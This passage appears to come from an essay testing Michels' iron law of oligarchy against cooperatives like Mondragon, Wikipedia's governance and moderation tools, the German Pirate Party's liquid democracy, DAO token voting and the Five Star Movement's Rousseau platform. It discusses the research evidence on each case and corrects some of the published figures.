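Mondragon is the most important case because most other worker cooperatives are small. It began in the Basque Country in 1956 and became a group of cooperatives with tens of thousands of workers. Christiaens (2024) describes it as an isolated survivor in a period when people had lost faith in cooperative government, partly because of Michels' law.

Members of each cooperative elect a board, which appoints the general manager. Lower-level managers are normally appointed too. A machine operator can therefore vote on the annual budget but may have no say over who plans her shifts.

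Mondragon reorganised in the late 1980s to compete in the European market, and the anthropologist Sharryn Kasmir documented how this affected workers. Some plants began to run their machines day and night, and others sent workers home early or kept them late without notice, depending on customer orders. At a Fagor washing-machine plant, consultants prescribed how a worker named Kris should move her hands, and managers expected her to work faster. She told Kasmir that she was nervous all the time, and her hand shook as she lit a cigarette.

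The worst changes came at the Copreci plant, which had introduced participative management in the 1970s. Managers there reduced each job to twelve movements they considered essential. Fagor's household appliance business still went bankrupt in 2013, after the Spanish housing market collapsed.

Kasmir's evidence shows that managers in a cooperative can treat members much as other employers treat their staff. It is weaker evidence of oligarchy, because members could still vote down managers' plans in their assemblies, and many may have thought the changes necessary to keep their jobs. They may have had only the managers' figures to judge by. The group's cooperatives have elected "social councils" that represent members as workers, but these mostly advise.

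In the late 2000s, Mondragon's car-parts cooperative Fagor Ederlan turned a subsidiary in the town of Tafalla into a cooperative so that hired workers there could become members. Many workers in the group's foreign plants still have no vote. Mondragon has therefore maintained member democracy in a large business, which is impossible according to the degeneration thesis. But this democracy covers only part of the workforce, and members have much less control over daily work than over the annual accounts.

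### Keeping chiefs from ruling

Stéphane Jaumier studied control over daily work by spending a year as an operative in a French cooperative sheet-metal factory with about thirty worker-owners. In 2017 he published an account of how the workers kept their chiefs from becoming real chiefs. He borrowed the idea from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres, who argued that some Amazonian peoples had chiefs but prevented them from giving orders.

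The factory had a manager and an elected board. Members criticised the board constantly, partly to remind it of the limits of its mandate. They also made fun of the chiefs and refused to treat them as a separate class of people. All this undermined the chiefs' authority without a formal vote.

Members checked one another's work. Jaumier and Daudigeos (2021), in *Resisting Work Degeneration in Collectivist-Democratic Organizations*, trace this to "craft ethics", the standards of the metalworking trade. If colleagues notice a bad weld and care about it, a supervisor has less to do. Jaumier and Daudigeos introduce the term "work degeneration" because most research on cooperatives examines who governs and neglects what happens to the work. Fagor's washing-machine plant is an obvious example of such degeneration.

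A welder can judge most of what his manager knows about welding, which makes the manager easier to contradict, but the welder may be far less confident about a loan agreement. Jaumier saw habits of criticism during his year in the factory, but a year is too short to show whether they survive a change of generation. These habits also depend on thirty people seeing their chief every day. In a company of 5,000, most workers would never have met the chief.

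### Diefenbach's iron threat

Thomas Diefenbach draws on this research in *Why Michels' 'iron law of oligarchy' is not an iron law* (2018), which appeared in the journal *Organization Studies* in 2019. He argues that Michels was wrong to call oligarchy inevitable and that democratic organisations have many ways to avoid it.

According to a summary by Lassila, Kimppa and colleagues (2020), a reading group in Finland, Diefenbach divides Michels' argument into six steps, from the division of labour to a closed caste of leaders. He disputes every step, mostly on theoretical grounds, because examples cannot disprove a law that sets no time limit.

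Diefenbach makes a good case that specialists need not lead and that subordinates need not obey strictly. A specialist can advise without leading, as the café's treasurer did in its early years. Diefenbach also expects most members of democratic organisations to keep a critical mind, citing Jaumier's metalworkers and the printers, who rejected some of their officials' proposals. The division of labour itself is much harder to reject. Pagkaki tried to do without specialists but could not find a second person to set its prices.

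Diefenbach ends by replacing the iron law with an "iron threat", a danger that is always present but does not always materialise. This disposes of the English slogan but is very close to Michels' German wording. Lassila and colleagues also wondered whether Diefenbach had refuted anything or had just restated the same problem more optimistically, though they admitted they had not read Michels.

They also complained that he overlooked scale, and his cases are weak on this point. Thirty metalworkers can meet in one room, so Michels' argument about size hardly applies to them. The printers' union, with roughly 100,000 members in the 1950s, was large enough to test the argument, and it shows that a large organisation can remain democratic for decades. But it had drifted towards oligarchy by the 1980s, so it does not show that a large organisation can remain democratic indefinitely.

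*Plebeian cooperativism*, by Christiaens, offers a more promising answer for large cooperatives. He accepts that they always tend towards oligarchy and wants institutions through which ordinary workers can contest managers' decisions. These institutions would have to do for thousands of people what complaints and jokes did in the sheet-metal factory. They would also need their own access to the company's records and their own way of writing to all the members, or they could only react to what the managers chose to tell them.

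## Wikis and Wikipedia's automated tools since 2001

A wiki is a website whose readers can edit its pages. The software saves every version of every page, with the time of each change and the account or internet address that made it. From the first day, members have access to these records and a way to reach one another. Wikipedia, which started in 2001, is the best-known wiki. Its volunteer administrators can also delete pages, lock them and block other users, and the software publishes a log of these actions.

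The four powers over information are therefore unusually widespread. The software collects the records, and nearly everyone can see them. Any editor can post on a discussion page and, because the rules are themselves wiki pages, propose a new rule or rewrite an old one. Thousands of people can take part without meeting in a hall.

This makes wikis a strong test of Michels' argument. If a few people come to rule even where they cannot monopolise the records, oligarchy does not depend on that monopoly. Some records are still private, however. Only administrators can read deleted pages, and only a few trusted users, called checkusers, can see the internet addresses behind accounts. Editors can also talk in private chats that leave no trace on the wiki. The public records are so large that most members never look at most of them.

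### One policy and 81 editors

In *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009), Piotr Konieczny looked for oligarchy in the history of one Wikipedia policy, "Verifiability", which requires articles to rely on reputable published sources. Konieczny had edited Wikipedia since 2003 and had been an administrator since 2005, so he knew the site well but also belonged to the group suspected of oligarchy.

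Konieczny reasoned that where anyone can rewrite the rules, power means having your changes survive. Between August 2003 and the end of 2006, about 255 registered editors changed the policy page 1,112 times. He set aside vandalism and small corrections, which left 81 editors who had made substantial changes or disputed them. He then asked whether the winners of these disputes were more likely to be administrators, members of Wikipedia's internal associations, long-serving editors or very active ones.

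Konieczny concluded that experienced Wikipedia editors formed, at most, a weak and unconscious oligarchy. Other editors were somewhat less likely to dispute changes by long-standing users. People who posted often on the policy's discussion page were better at getting other people's changes thrown out. This link explained a little over a quarter of the variation in such disputes, and the other links explained about a tenth each. Being an administrator or belonging to an association made no significant difference.

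In Konieczny's counts, editors disputed 41% of administrators' changes but 67% of everyone else's. With only 81 people in the analysis, a real advantage for administrators could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Administrators also made up 33 of the 81 (some of them gained the post later), although Wikipedia had only 1,182 administrators among more than four million accounts. That is about 0.03% of accounts, not the 0.28% he gives, though many of the accounts were surely inactive.

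The page was also hard for anyone to change. Only 14% of disputed edits survived the first week or so, and 19 of the 81 editors only undid other people's changes. This protected what the earliest authors had written, even if they had left.

Konieczny thought that Wikipedia's public archives were one of its main defences against oligarchy. Editors could plot in private, but they eventually had to argue their case on a page that everyone could read. He also thought Wikipedia resembled the printers' union, because its administrators were unpaid and kept writing articles alongside everyone else. There was no limit on the number of administrators. Dissatisfied editors could also threaten to leave, since they could legally copy the whole encyclopedia and start a rival, as Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger did with Citizendium. But a copy does not bring the readers with it, which weakens the threat.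 Wikipedia's list of such rivals had over a hundred entries in 2007, and none came close to it in size.

Administrators were difficult to remove, and the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that acts as Wikipedia's court, could deliberate in private. Konieczny worried that the committee's experienced judges might one day become a government.

### Testing the law on 683 wikis

In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger sample. They used the complete public records of wikis hosted by Wikia, a company Wikipedia's founder Jimmy Wales started with Angela Beesley in 2004. Its wikis covered subjects such as video games, television series and food.

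They began with 76,473 wikis. Most were tiny, with a median of six contributors, so Shaw and Hill kept the 1% with the most contributors and dropped those with damaged data. This left 683 wikis, with a median of 218 contributors and seven administrators. They tested three hypotheses about what happens as a wiki gains contributors:

- The wiki becomes less likely to appoint a new administrator.
- Administrators make more edits to the "project" pages, where members write and discuss the rules, for a given total of edits to those pages.
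- Administrators undo more edits by experienced contributors, for a given number of edits by such people.

The hypotheses about appointments and project pages concern whether a few people keep authority. The hypothesis about undone edits is a rough test of whether leaders' aims drift from those of the members. To exclude vandals from this test, Shaw and Hill counted people as experienced only if at least five of their edits had survived and others had undone no more than a quarter of their work.

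Shaw and Hill divided each wiki's history into weeks, which gave them 146,858 observations. Weeks from the same wiki resemble one another, so treating them as independent would make the results look far too certain. They therefore used multilevel models, which give every wiki its own baseline and estimate a common effect of size. The models also control for the wiki's age, its number of pages and administrators, and how many people edited that week and how much.

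All three hypotheses held. When a wiki's number of contributors grows about 2.7-fold (one natural-log unit), for example from 218 to 593, its odds of appointing an administrator in a given week are expected to fall by 19%, all else equal. Wikis appointed an administrator in only about 2% of weeks, and a 2% chance would fall to about 1.6%. Seattle Wiki, which Shaw and Hill use as an illustration, kept gaining contributors until the data end in 2010 but had appointed no administrator since late 2005.

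The other two effects are much smaller than the paper suggests. According to the text of the accepted manuscript, a 1% rise in contributors goes with 3% more project edits by administrators and 5% more undone edits. But the coefficients in its table are 0.025 and 0.045, and because both sides of the equation are in logarithms, the increases should be only about 0.025% and 0.045%. The published percentages roughly fit a rise of one log unit in contributors instead. If a wiki doubled its contributors, administrators would make about 2% more project edits and undo about 3% more edits by experienced people. Shaw and Hill say that for a typical wiki these effects amount to fractions of an edit per week.

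The result on appointments also holds everything else constant as a wiki gains contributors, which does not happen in real wikis. If contributors, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all double, the coefficients in the same table imply that the odds of a new appointment in a given week rise by about 10%. Administrators would still become scarcer relative to members, but this looks more like slow recruitment than a refusal to appoint new administrators.

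Shaw and Hill conclude that a small group "present at the beginning" monopolises formal authority. Their models count appointments but do not track individual administrators or departures, so they cannot establish that the same people stay in charge. The models also do not show what the other members wanted, and an administrator who undoes an experienced contributor's edit may have the support of most of the wiki's members.

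The study shows a consistent trend across hundreds of organisations, which a study of a single union cannot do. The results were similar when Shaw and Hill included only the largest 300 or 100 wikis. They also found that as wikis grew, fewer people, including both administrators and ordinary members, worked on the project pages for a given amount of activity there. This happened although everybody could read the records, so secrecy cannot be the whole explanation.

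### Old rules and new offices

Heaberlin and DeDeo (2015), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, studied fifteen years of links among the pages that set out and interpret Wikipedia's norms. The earliest users created norms that came to dominate the network, and later growth preserved or even strengthened these early features. The central norms concerned neutrality, verifiability, civility and consensus.

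Heaberlin and DeDeo call this consistent with the iron law, but a rule can last without the same people staying in power. A chess club may keep its 1950 constitution because nobody has wanted another one. Someone who joined Wikipedia in its second decade had less chance to shape its principles than someone who joined in 2002, but to call that oligarchy, we would need to know that later editors wanted different principles and could not get them.

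Heaberlin and DeDeo also say that their findings complement accounts of gradual decentralisation. One such account, *Decentralization in Wikipedia Governance* (Forte, Larco and Bruckman, 2009), draws on interviews with twenty people who had held various responsibilities on the English edition, and describes governance spreading outwards. These interviewees may view the system favourably, but both accounts can be true. A group of military history enthusiasts can decide how to organise its own articles while the founders' principles of neutrality and verifiability remain in place.

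Konieczny's findings differ from Shaw and Hill's partly because they measured different things. Konieczny compared editors on one page of an enormous wiki and found that rank gave little advantage. Shaw and Hill followed much smaller wikis over time and found a slight movement towards concentration. An organisation can move towards oligarchy and still be far from it. Size probably also has different effects at the two scales. Seven administrators can all know one another and agree on everything, but the English Wikipedia had more than a thousand, and administrators were on both sides in about one in five of the disputes Konieczny analysed.

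### Filters and the loss of newcomers

By 2007 Wikipedia had grown so fast that volunteers could not check every change by hand, so they built software to help. ClueBot NG removes obvious vandalism automatically, and Huggle ranks recent edits by how suspicious they look so that volunteers can reject the bad ones quickly.

The number of active editors has fallen since that year. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) attributes the fall to the site becoming much less welcoming. The share of newcomers who meant well and did useful work had not changed since 2006, but established editors were rejecting more of their work. The paper names the automated tools as one cause of the loss of newcomers. It also reports that the rules had become harder to change, especially for newcomers. In the University of Minnesota's *Wikipedia inadvertently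 causing its own decline in participation*, Aaron Halfaker says that a new editor now has to get past "the impersonal wall of semi-automated rejection".

Rejecting an edit with an automated tool takes a moment, while a newcomer may need an evening to find out which rule she broke and where to appeal. The tools therefore give more power to editors who already know the rules, even though those editors gain no new office. They also reduce the number of future critics, since someone who leaves after a week will never stand for administrator or rewrite a policy.

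Nobody seems to have intended this. The volunteers wanted to keep vandals out, and without the filters Wikipedia might have lost readers and editors for other reasons. Michels thought oligarchy arises from practical solutions to practical problems, whatever the members intend, and the filters fit that description well. The study is observational, however, so it cannot establish how many newcomers would have stayed if the tools had been gentler.

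### What a coloured flag does

A later study, *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020), provides firmer evidence about cause and effect. It examined a tool that marks suspicious edits and leaves people to decide what to do about them. A machine-learning system called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. If the score passes a cutoff, editors who have switched the tool on see a coloured flag beside the edit in the list of recent changes: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging".

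TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied whether the flags made moderation fairer. Moderators tend to distrust edits by people without an account, whom the list identifies only by internet address. Many of these edits are vandalism, but a moderator who concentrates on this group will treat harmless edits harshly and miss bad ones by registered users.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits just above and just below a cutoff, because flagged edits are usually worse than unflagged ones and comparing all of them would not isolate the flag's effect. If the cutoff is 0.50, edits scoring 0.499 and 0.501 are practically the same, but only the second is flagged, so the flag probably caused any sudden jump in rejections at that point. The researchers used edits within 0.03 of each cutoff, from 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020, and allowed for the gradual rise in rejections as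 scores increase.

On the English edition, a yellow flag raised the chance that someone would revert (undo) an edit within two days from about 6% to 17%. An orange flag raised it from about 25% to 47%, and a red one from about 73% to 80%. The table gives the estimates for different kinds of editor. Most committed editors create a user page (a profile page) early on, so registered editors without one are mostly newcomers.

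| Flag and kind of editor | Chance of a revert just below the cutoff | Chance just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, no account | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow, account | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Orange, no account | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange, account | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Yellow, account but no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow, account and user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, moderators were far more likely to revert unregistered editors than registered editors whose edits the system scored about the same. An orange flag cut this gap from 18 percentage points to about 6, and a yellow flag cut it from about 9 to 5. The gap narrowed because flags made moderators more likely to revert both groups, but especially registered editors. At the red cutoff, the flag had a bigger effect on unregistered editors, but this comparison is less reliable because far fewer edits score that high and programs on some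 editions revert them automatically.

By contrast, a yellow flag widened the gap in the chance of a revert between registered editors with and without a user page, from under 2 percentage points to almost 11. It raised the chance by about 12 points for those without a user page, but by only about 3 for those with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues detected no such difference at the orange and red cutoffs. The yellow cutoff matters most in practice, however, because about 14 million edits fell near it, six times as many as near the orange one.

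One possible reason is that ORES is somewhat biased against editors without user pages, so their flagged edits may be less damaging than their scores indicate. But ORES is even more biased against people without accounts, and the gap between them and account holders still narrowed. Moderators may also let a flagged edit pass when they recognise the editor's name. The flags reduced the advantage of having an account but left established editors with most of theirs.

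TeBlunthuis and colleagues also looked at controversial reverts, which are reverts that a third editor then undoes. Orange and red flags made these slightly rarer for unregistered editors. With an orange flag, for example, the controversial share of all reverts fell from about 3.1% to 2.8%. Moderators may have made fewer mistakes, or other editors may have been less willing to undo a revert that the software appeared to support. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

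The scores are public and any user can switch the flags on, so established editors have no monopoly on the records here either. But few readers could say where the cutoffs lie, and the cutoffs largely determine which edits anyone will look at. Setting them resembles the chairman's power to set the agenda. The people who run the software adjusted the cutoffs when editors complained, which gave more influence to those who knew enough to complain.

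### How a few administrators captured Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia makes most of its own rules and chooses its own administrators. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and used it to spread far-right versions of history. Its article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp that Croatia's fascist government ran during the Second World War, described it as a "collection and labor camp". The group blocked editors who objected.

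For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed fifteen people to find out why the Croatian Wikipedia was captured but the Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were not. The four editions are separate, although their speakers understand one another.

The founders of Croatian Wikipedia became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a new set of administrators took over. For a while, one of them was almost the only active "bureaucrat", the rank that can appoint and remove administrators. Another gathered a personal following and moved discussions to private channels on Discord and Telegram. There the group agreed on its positions before presenting them on the wiki as though everybody shared them, much as the friends Freeman described did by having dinner together before the meeting.

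According to one interviewee, a steward (an elected volunteer with powers over all editions), the leader also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. Checkusers are supposed to catch people who run several accounts, using one of the few records on Wikipedia that the public cannot see. The group used multiple accounts to rig elections of administrators. With its own checkusers in place, it controlled that record, and its members had little reason to fear being caught. The steward said that one checkuser eventually fabricated data to clear himself.

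The edits remained public, so critics could see what the administrators were doing to the Jasenovac article. They published long complaints about it, but for years they had no way to remove the administrators. Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators had no procedure for removing them, and the edition had no adopted policy on when they could block people. One editor compared the administrators to medieval lords. Open records are therefore a much weaker defence than Konieczny hoped if their readers have no power to act.

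Kharazian and colleagues name three conditions that together made the capture possible: the edition was a valuable target, its leadership was closed, and it ran on personal relationships instead of formal rules. The Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions were protected mainly because they were less attractive targets. Bosnian Wikipedia was read on a quarter as many devices as the Croatian edition. Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia had no national community behind it, and one editor called it a place for "outcasts".

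Serbian Wikipedia had about as many readers as the Croatian edition, which made it just as tempting a target for a takeover. But one of its founders had at first offered administrator powers to anyone who edited for a month, and bureaucrat powers to anyone who edited for two. This brought in people with different politics, and one editor estimated that they were split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers. The edition also adopted rules for removing administrators. Only people who had been active for at least three months and had edited recently could vote in administrator elections, which made fake accounts less useful. A local charity, Wikimedia Serbia, brought in new volunteers and made it harder for a takeover to go unnoticed.

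Serbian Wikipedia had more active editors than the Croatian edition but was less oligarchic. Its size may have helped, since watching for abuse takes many volunteers. The rival camps resembled the printers' two parties, because each side had a reason to follow what the other was doing.

The comparison is limited because none of the three researchers speaks the languages fluently, and two former Croatian administrators said to have played key roles did not answer interview requests. The two editions also differed in several ways, so nobody can tell whether open recruitment, written rules or the local charity mattered most. Although the Serbian edition avoided capture, it still contained bias, such as an early article on the Srebrenica massacre that played down the killings.

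The Croatian administrators lost power by 2020, largely because volunteers kept pressing the case against them. Many were removed from office, and the worst offenders were banned from Wikipedia. The edition's editors have since begun to write the rules it lacked. As in the car workers' union, members needed outside help, though here much of the pressure came from other volunteers.

### The dispute over AI summaries

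The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, leaves nearly all decisions about articles to the volunteers. But it controls the software, and so what readers see around the articles. In June 2025 it announced a two-week trial of summaries written by a language model. These would appear above articles for some readers of the mobile site who opted in. Editors objected strongly on a public discussion page. They feared errors and did not want text that no volunteer had written to appear under Wikipedia's name. The Foundation paused the trial within days.

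In this dispute the volunteers were the indispensable side, because the Foundation could not have hired enough people to do their work. The public discussion page also let them see at once how many others agreed. However, the editors who follow such pages are mostly experienced, and they were deciding for a vast number of readers whom nobody had asked. Some of those readers might have liked a short summary.

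In March 2026 the editors of English Wikipedia went further and banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation. The ban should spare volunteers a lot of tedious checking. But nobody can reliably prove that a machine wrote a given paragraph, so experienced editors will often have to judge by style, and a newcomer who writes stiffly may struggle to convince them that the words are her own.

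## Parties and token-voted projects that decide by software since 2009

From about 2009, several new political parties tried to let tens of thousands of members decide questions by voting on the party's website, whereas Wikipedia's editors settle most questions by argument. Online voting removes Michels' problem of finding a hall big enough for all the members, since they can vote from home in a minute, but someone still has to read the proposals.

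The German Pirate Party, part of a movement that began in Sweden with demands for looser copyright laws, adopted a voting platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010. Over the next three years or so, its members voted on 6,517 proposals, more than five a day. A member who spent ten minutes reading each one would have needed 54 minutes every day. This was roughly the situation Bernstein had joked about, in which a citizen finds a heap of ballots on his desk every Sunday.

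### Votes that members can take back

LiquidFeedback uses transferable delegation, usually called liquid democracy. Members can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on together with their own. If Anna delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Clara, Clara casts three votes. Anna can delegate her vote on everything, on one policy area or on a single issue, and she can take it back at any time. Lewis Carroll proposed a similar scheme in 1884 that let election candidates pass on the votes they had received.

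In theory, this is a good reply to Michels' argument about indispensable leaders, because a Pirate could dismiss a delegate with a click and vote directly the next day. The platform also spread the four powers over information widely. Any member could write a proposal or an alternative to someone else's, and it went to a vote if enough people supported it. The software recorded every vote under a pseudonym, and any party member could get a copy of the whole database.

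Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015), in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, used daily copies of that database from August 2010 to November 2013. It held 13,836 users, 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations. Most users received no delegations, and only 38 ever had more than 100. The inequality grew over time. Early on, small groups of members tended to delegate to one another on different subjects, but later most delegations went to "super-voters" who did not delegate back.

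The system had almost 14,000 users, but the figures work out at only about 77 votes per proposal. If that count leaves out delegated votes, as it seems to, a super-voter with a hundred delegations could outweigh everyone who voted directly on a typical proposal.

Kling and colleagues distinguished between having the power to decide a vote and using it. Suppose 100 votes are at stake and one delegate, who holds 30 of them, votes yes. If the other 70 split 40 to 30 in favour, the proposal passes even without her votes. She could have defeated it by voting no, so she had power but did not use it to change the result. If the others split 30 to 40 against, the proposal passes only because of her votes, so she has used her power.

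Delegates with many votes, or super-voters, could often decide the outcome, but on average they reversed it in only about one in three of those cases. They also sided with the majority more often than ordinary voters did. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes, 84.9% of results stayed the same. They conclude that super-voters used their power wisely, and suggest that public voting and the threat of losing their delegations restrained them.

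The word "wisely" seems too generous. The remaining 15% would be nearly a thousand proposals. Removing the delegated votes also treats everyone who delegated as an abstainer, so the comparison cannot show what those people would have wanted. Some evidence suggests they would often have disagreed with their delegates. When a member and a future delegate had both voted on the same proposal, they had agreed 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random users. At that rate, a delegate casting 30 votes would agree with about 18 of the 29 people who delegated to her and disagree with the other 11.

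Delegates also made proposals easier to pass. Members who voted directly grew more critical with experience, and their approval rate fell from about 80% to below 50%. Proposals typically needed a two-thirds majority, so hardly any would eventually have passed on direct votes alone. With delegated votes included, approval settled at about 70%, which Kling and colleagues call a stabilising effect, though experienced members who opposed most proposals might have disagreed with that description.

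Still, this is not oligarchy by the definition used here, because the super-voters mostly voted with the majority and anyone who had delegated a vote to them could take it back. The party also used the platform mainly to survey opinion and prepare proposals for its congresses, which limited the damage a super-voter could do. Members worried about what super-voters might do with their power. After a party congress in 2011 they argued over whether super-voters made the system undemocratic, and many stopped using it. Kling and colleagues warn that super-voters' restraint at one time is no reason to expect it later.

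*The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) accepts that the super-voters behaved responsibly but argues that it would still be better to spread power more evenly. It proposes that members name several acceptable delegates and that an algorithm choose among them so that nobody collects too many votes. This would probably work, but members would know less about who was voting for them, and whoever maintained the algorithm would gain some of the influence it took from the super-voters.

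### How few people make a majority

A simple way to measure concentration is to count the fewest people who together hold more than half the votes. Suppose 100 members have one vote each. Three delegates hold 30, 15 and 10 votes, including their own, and the other 45 members vote for themselves. The three delegates together hold 55 votes, so the count is three. If only 9 of the 45 turn out, 64 votes are cast, and the two biggest delegates have a majority with 45. If only 4 turn out, the biggest delegate has a majority alone, with 30 votes out of 59.

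Researchers use this count, called the Nakamoto coefficient, to study decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. People who hold the project's tradable tokens vote on how to change its software and spend its money. In 2021 the token holders of Uniswap, an exchange for digital currencies, controlled about 4 billion dollars and gave 20 million of it to a new lobbying group.

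Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, examined Uniswap, the lending service Compound and ENS, which registers names on the Ethereum blockchain. In all three, token holders must delegate their tokens, to themselves or to someone else, before the tokens can be used to vote. In March 2022, a majority of the delegated votes was held by 8 of 1,766 delegates in Compound, 11 of 5,784 in Uniswap and 18 of 11,597 in ENS.

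Low turnout shrinks these numbers further, as in the example. Fewer than 10% of all tokens were cast in an average vote at Compound or Uniswap, while about 70% of shareholders vote at American companies. Recently, only about 20 delegates voted on each Compound proposal. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) cites another count for Compound, in which three voters on average held a majority of the votes cast.

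More recent figures do not show concentration rising everywhere. In *Fairness in Token Delegation*, Messias and Ide (2025) found that by June 2025 it took 13 delegates to make a majority at Compound, 16 at Uniswap and one at ENS. The Compound and Uniswap figures are somewhat higher than in 2022. The ENS delegate may be voting with the project's own reserves, since Pahari and colleagues found that ENS had allowed tokens in its treasury to be registered for voting. If so, the ENS figure is due more to a badly drawn rule than to one delegate's control of the project.

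Messias and Ide blame delegation for much of the inequality. Tally, the website where many holders choose a delegate, lists the delegates with the most votes first by default, which may bring them still more. This is plausible, but they did not test whether a different order would change anyone's choice. Their counts are also mixed. At Compound, 19 addresses held half the tokens, and delegation reduced the number needed for a majority to 13. At Uniswap, at most 8 addresses held half the tokens, but a majority took 16 delegates, so delegation there spread power out, or at least left some large holdings unused.

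Pahari and colleagues studied the 48 active public DAOs on Ethereum with the biggest treasuries. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power.

### A public ledger and votes for sale

Token-voted projects record every token, delegation and vote on a ledger that anyone can read, so no official can keep the records private. Voting power still became concentrated, which is strong evidence that open records are not enough to prevent oligarchy.

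The ledger lists addresses instead of people, and one investor can own many addresses. Fritsch and colleagues traced token transfers and found groups of addresses that probably had a single owner, possibly the venture capital firm a16z, which lends voting power to chosen delegates. In Uniswap and Compound, an address can delegate to only one other, so a holder who wants several delegates has to split the tokens among several addresses. Power may be more concentrated than the published counts suggest.

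The more basic reason is that a token is a vote that people can buy. A member of Michels' party had one vote however rich he was, while someone with a thousand Uniswap tokens has a thousand votes. Founders and early investors usually start with a large share of the tokens. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) compares ten DAOs and finds that in many of them wealthier holders were also more likely to vote. The least concentrated of the ten was Proof of Humanity, which gives each person one vote.

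People seem to buy tokens to vote on particular proposals. Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023), in *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that ownership shifted shortly before 1,202 of 8,116 votes, or 14.81%. In about a fifth of DAOs, the project's own contributors decided at least one proposal by themselves. According to Pahari and colleagues, one person bought a large number of tokens in Aave, another lending service, and held them just long enough to vote on two proposals that would have harmed the service.

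Some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens for a time, so that a raider cannot vote and sell soon afterwards. None of the DAOs in the sample that lock tokens has suffered such a raid. But at Curve, an exchange, a holder has to lock tokens for four years to get the most votes and the biggest share of the profits. Few people want to do that, so many hand their tokens to a firm called Convex, which locks them, passes on most of the profits and gives the holder a tradable substitute. Convex keeps the votes and now has 53% of the voting power at Curve. Similar intermediaries have 57% at Angle and 65% at Balancer, so a single organisation holds a majority in each of the three projects.

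Nobody designed the lock to put Convex in charge, and Pahari and colleagues describe a similar unintended effect of registration, which lets DAOs exclude tokens that should not vote. In the 36 DAOs that require it, on average only 21% of eligible tokens are registered, partly because people keep tokens on commercial exchanges that do not vote. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, but after an outcry it withdrew and said it had made a mistake. Unless an exchange votes with its customers' tokens, nobody does. Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges pass the votes back to customers in proportion to what they own, which seems sensible.

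This part of the DAO evidence supports Michels best, because power shifted as a side effect, as it did with Wikipedia's filters. The rest has little bearing on his law. Michels began with equal members, while a DAO is closer to a company whose shareholders know from the start that more money buys more votes. The big holders also seldom had to overrule anyone. Fritsch and colleagues found that large and small delegates disagreed on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals and one Uniswap proposal. The delegates may really have agreed, or the small ones may not have bothered to oppose a vote they were bound to lose.

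### The association that ran Rousseau

Nobody has to trust an official to count the votes on a blockchain. Political parties mostly run their votes on ordinary servers, whose administrators can see and do things that members cannot.

The comedian Beppe Grillo and the digital strategist Gianroberto Casaleggio founded Italy's Five Star Movement in 2009, promising that members would govern through the internet. Roberto Fico, one of its politicians, said the idea was to make politics as direct as booking a flight on Ryanair. In 2016 the movement opened a voting platform called Rousseau, after the philosopher whose demanding idea of democracy Michels had used as his standard. A separate association ran the platform, which belonged to neither the party nor its members. Casaleggio's son Davide, who held no elected office in the movement, led the association from the same premises as the family's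 consulting firm.

In the summer of 2017 a hacker published the names of Five Star supporters and claimed to have voted several times, according to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site. The country's data protection authority investigated for two years and fined the association 50,000 euros in April 2019. Blitz Quotidiano's *M5S, 50mila euro di multa a Rousseau* gives its main findings, which come close to a list of what a voting system should avoid:

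- A table stored outside the platform, in a telephone company's data centre, linked each vote to the voter's phone number and membership ID. The association said it had deleted the phone numbers, but the ID was enough to identify the voter.
- Staff shared passwords, so nobody could tell which of them had done what.
- The system kept no adequate log that would let an inspector check afterwards whether anyone had interfered.
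- From the opening of a vote until the association certified the result, sometimes days after voting had closed, people with access could read, copy, change or delete the votes.

The authority found that staff could have tampered with votes, but did not find that they had. Without proper logs, the association could not have proved that no tampering had occurred. Associated Press (2019) reported that the association accused the authority's president, a former member of parliament for the rival Democratic Party, of bias. His past was fair to mention, but it has no bearing on whether the staff shared passwords.

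The Pirates' votes had been public, so everyone could see how delegates voted. Rousseau's votes were supposed to be secret, but the people running the platform, unlike other members, could find out how each member had voted. This was worse than either a properly open ballot or a properly secret one. A local politician hoping for the leaders' favour might reasonably have hesitated to vote against them.

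In 2021, the list of members became leverage in a dispute between the Five Star Movement's leaders and Davide Casaleggio. The leaders wanted Giuseppe Conte, a former prime minister, to take over, and needed a vote of the members to approve him and a new constitution. Casaleggio's association said that Five Star's members of parliament owed it about 450,000 euros in fees, and it broke with the movement in April. It also refused to hand over the members' details, arguing that the movement had no valid legal representative to receive them. For some weeks, one of the largest parties in Italy could not contact its own members to hold a vote.

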